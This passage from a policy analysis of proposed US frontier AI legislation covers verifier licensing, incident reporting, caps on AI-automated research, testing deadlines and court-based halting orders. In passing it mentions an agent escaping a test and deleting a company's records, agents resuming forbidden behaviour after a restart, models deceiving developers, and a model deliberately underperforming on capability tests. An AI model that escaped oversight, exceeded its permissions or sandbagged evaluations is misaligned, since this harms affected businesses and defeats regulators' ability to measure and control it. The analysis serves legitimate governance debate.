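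Supporters of private verifiers think the government cannot keep up alone. In endorsements of the July bill collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan by OpenAI, notes that this industry would have to be built from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent. Competition could also make verifiers more lenient, because the companies they examine choose and pay them.

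The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verifiers a reason to report problems rather than be lenient. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone noticed its carelessness.

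The bill's test of adequacy is also permissive. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $20 billion. The developer and its customers could receive most of the benefits while other people bore most of the damage. A binding standard like SAFE's could instead set a maximum level of danger that applies regardless of profit.

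### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have written CAISI into law, given it $300 million over three years and let it oversee audits of the largest developers. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption of state law would make it harmful on balance.

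*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors split the draft into smaller bills to avoid sending one bill to as many as eight committees. They introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers basic duties | Above $50 million | None, if the model took more than 10^26 operations |
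| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | A yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State law | Three-year freeze on rules for development | No new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |

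The July bill covers companies that spend heavily before they earn anything, but it does not apply all of its requirements to them. It defines a developer as "large" only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned $40 million would have to report incidents but would not need an audit.

The duty to report incidents is broader than California's. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft counted some incidents that hurt nobody, but left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill added deception and also counts any loss of control. It would almost certainly cover the hypothetical incident in which an agent escaped from a test and deleted a logistics company's records. The power to stop a model is much narrower. The Secretary could suspend development, internal use or release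 only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The July bill also lets the regulator raise its compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it as algorithms improve.

In November Trahan changed the bill's treatment of state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that her new summary calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. It may be hard to say which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in the July bill, but only California's law protects whistleblowers. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would have to follow the stricter rule on each point.

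The bill has lost some Republican support because of the change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors for the July version, three from each party, and one of them, Scott Peters, praised it for setting uniform standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him.

### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would apply to a company's whole research programme, rather than to one model at a time as a licence like MONITOR's would.

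Under the passage that Hashim and colleagues quote, companies specify the bounds as well as obey them. If CAISI could not reject the number a company proposed, the company could choose one it never expected to reach.

A limit on capabilities needs a measure. CAISI might use the length of the programming tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It could then forbid a company to more than double this length every six months. If the company's last model managed tasks of length L₀, a new model t months later could manage at most:

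L₁ = L₀ × 2^(t/6)

Under the limit, a company whose model handles eight-hour tasks could have one that handles 32-hour tasks a year later. Without the limit, the company would reach 64 hours in that year if the task length doubled every four months.

Tests are imprecise, however. If each measurement can be off by 25% either way, a true doubling could look like anything from a 1.2-fold to a 3.3-fold increase, so CAISI could prove only large breaches. A company might also break the limit before anyone measured the model. To prevent this, CAISI could require periodic tests during training and a pause once the score reached the limit. Even then, a company could keep the score low by testing the model without its best tools, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly.

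Inputs are easier to count. The simplest limit would cover training compute, but it would miss better algorithms. Suppose CAISI lets a company double its training compute every year, while better algorithms halve the compute required for a given ability each year. The company's effective compute then grows fourfold a year. To hold that growth to a doubling, CAISI would have to freeze the company's training compute. If AI researchers sped up algorithmic improvement to fourfold a year, the company would have to halve its training compute each year.

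A cap on automated research would address this acceleration more directly. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal from Governor Newsom's administration to limit the share of a company's computing power that may be used for AI research done by AI systems. Under a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for this work. Inspectors could check data centres' records of which jobs ran on which chips.

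They would still have to decide what each job was for. A company could label research as product testing, rent chips through a subsidiary or move the work abroad. The July FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and SAFE could do the same with chips. Work abroad is harder to detect, though American companies would remain subject to American law.

A company could also put a person in charge in name only. If one engineer has to approve 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each. Inspectors could ask her to explain a random sample of her approvals and check how often she refuses. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control would be a useful test, because it requires that an identifiable person be able to notice a serious problem and interrupt the work in time.

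The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which two representatives, one from each party, introduced in August, could supply some of the necessary data. CAISI would track AI systems' ability to do AI research and could ask developers how much work they complete without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies that automate most could decline. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes requiring companies to report on automation every quarter and within four business days of an important change.

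Of these limits, a cap on computing power for automated research looks the most practical, because inspectors can check it against physical equipment and it doesn't affect most commercial work. It would still be crude and would stop some harmless experiments.

### Evaluation with a deadline

Congress could also make testing compulsory without letting the testers block a release. A developer would have to hand over its model for, say, 30 days, and could then release it whatever the testers found. The testers' influence would come from publishing their findings. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the release began. If a law had required AISI to publish them on the day testing ended, the first customers could have read them before using the model.

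Several proposals contain parts of this design. The Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would set up testing before deployment, according to the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing and bar models from the market until they had taken part in it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

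A deadline prevents a slow or hostile agency from turning a test into a ban, but it also rewards a developer that stalls. If the company takes 12 days to provide a version without safety filters, the testers have only 18 of the 30 days left to examine it. The testing period should start once the testers have the access they need.

The agency would also need enough staff. If five developers each released six models a year, the agency would have to do 30 evaluations, or 900 days of work for one team. Two teams working every day of the year could not finish them all, so some models would be released untested.

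American merger law has worked in a similar way since 1976. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but the extra time starts only after the companies have supplied them. To block the merger, officials generally have to persuade a judge.

### Stopping development through the courts

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a faster procedure for emergencies. The law would name a senior office whose holder could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall the model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would stay in force while the judge considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence that the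 model was causing or would soon cause severe harm.

In the Fable 5 dispute, the Commerce Secretary sent his letter on Friday 12 June. Under this procedure, he would have had to be in court by Monday, and Anthropic could have presented its evidence that the danger was minor. The restriction might have ended within days instead of lasting 18, or the government might have revealed a danger that the public still does not know about.

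ARI's plan would also require each developer to specify in its framework when development must stop. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This makes the plan stronger than its emergency power alone would. The regulator would set binding standards, and the government would do all the testing until private verifiers were ready to help.

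Anthropic gave lawmakers a weaker draft in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could act only against an imminent risk of roughly the size defined in the July FRONTIER Act. Unlike under ARI's plan, the model would keep running until the judge ruled. OpenAI's agents resumed forbidden behaviour within days of a restart, so even an expedited hearing could come too late.

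Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. This is plausible because officials would lose the improvised power they used in June. But that power rests on a disputed reading of export law, and a judge might take it away without replacing it.

In September, senators from both parties were considering a role for the courts. They also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

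### Constitutional objections to a licence

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, has warned that an overly restrictive approach may invite legal challenge (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). MONITOR's licence and SAFE's limits on research would be the most likely targets.

The main objection is based on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop someone from publishing until an official agrees. Some appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, so a developer could argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint. This argument is strongest for open models, whose makers publish the weights for others to study.

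The government would reply that it may regulate what a program does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed. An agent that breaks into servers seems an easier case for the government, since nobody is using it to communicate.

A licence might survive even if courts treated release as speech, provided the procedure was fair. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, partly because a cinema owner had to go to court to overturn a ban. The court said the censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and that a judge must then decide promptly. ARI's 72-hour limit fits this rule well. A similar deadline and published criteria would make MONITOR easier to defend, because courts also dislike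 licences that officials can refuse for any reason.

The law on controlling research is less settled. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication had printed similar material. SAFE's limits would restrict researchers' experiments but not what they publish. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to experiment, and federal law already requires permission to test new drugs on people. A cap on chips would therefore be much safer legally than a ban on studying a particular algorithm.

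Congress also needs authority to regulate models that companies never release, which is why the July FRONTIER Act repeatedly refers to "interstate or foreign commerce". In 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. A model that writes the code for a company's products has a much closer connection to commerce.

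A further objection is that Congress would be leaving too large a decision to CAISI. The Supreme Court lets agencies make important choices if a statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has not struck down a grant of power to an agency on this ground since 1935. But in recent years it has also required clear statutory wording for powers of great economic importance. SAFE's express reference to growth in capabilities would help meet that requirement. The bill would be easier to defend if its final text also stated the danger a limit must address and the evidence CAISI must consider.

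### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, the standards and embedded evaluators would start in September 2028. If the FRONTIER Act were signed the same day, the July timetable would require the regulator's main rules by late August 2027 and the companies' frameworks by March 2028.

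A new agency needs time to hire people, draft standards and consider public comments. Until federal standards are ready, Congress could require developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, as California already does.

Delay is a particular problem for a limit on growth. If a company increased its training compute fourfold each year, it would reach eight times its original level in 18 months, and a limit that started from there would allow far more compute than one that started today. Companies might also rush to expand before the limit applied. Congress could remove this incentive by measuring growth from each company's level on the day the law passed.

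Wiblin thinks AI systems might do nearly all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. The forecast is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, only SAFE's emergency power would be available by then.

### Votes and a likely veto

None of the bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The November elections improved their chances. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

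The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so at least four Republicans would have to vote to do so. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. President Trump would be a larger obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

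OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Uniform national rules were the main benefit to the industry of accepting federal oversight, and a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, removes much of that benefit. Schruers still wants a consistent national standard. His association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the association's own assumptions. A bill could still give developers some protection from another sudden restriction like the one on Fable 5.

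Safety advocates and consumer groups have gained influence over whether federal law should override state law. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, was among those that scrutinised the preemption in the June draft. The group later endorsed the July bill, which interfered less with the states. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and says that a weak federal law should not override any state rules on frontier AI. Amodei said in November that he opposed broad preemption, although Anthropic's draft from the previous month would have overridden certain state laws.

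The committees may matter as much as the sponsors. Maria Cantwell previously chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and could do so again. Her framework calls for federal standards and for independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, so she might be open to parts of all three bills. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

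Agreement on disclosure and outside audits seems more likely than agreement on licences or limits on growth. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that these measures would be enough, because outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools.
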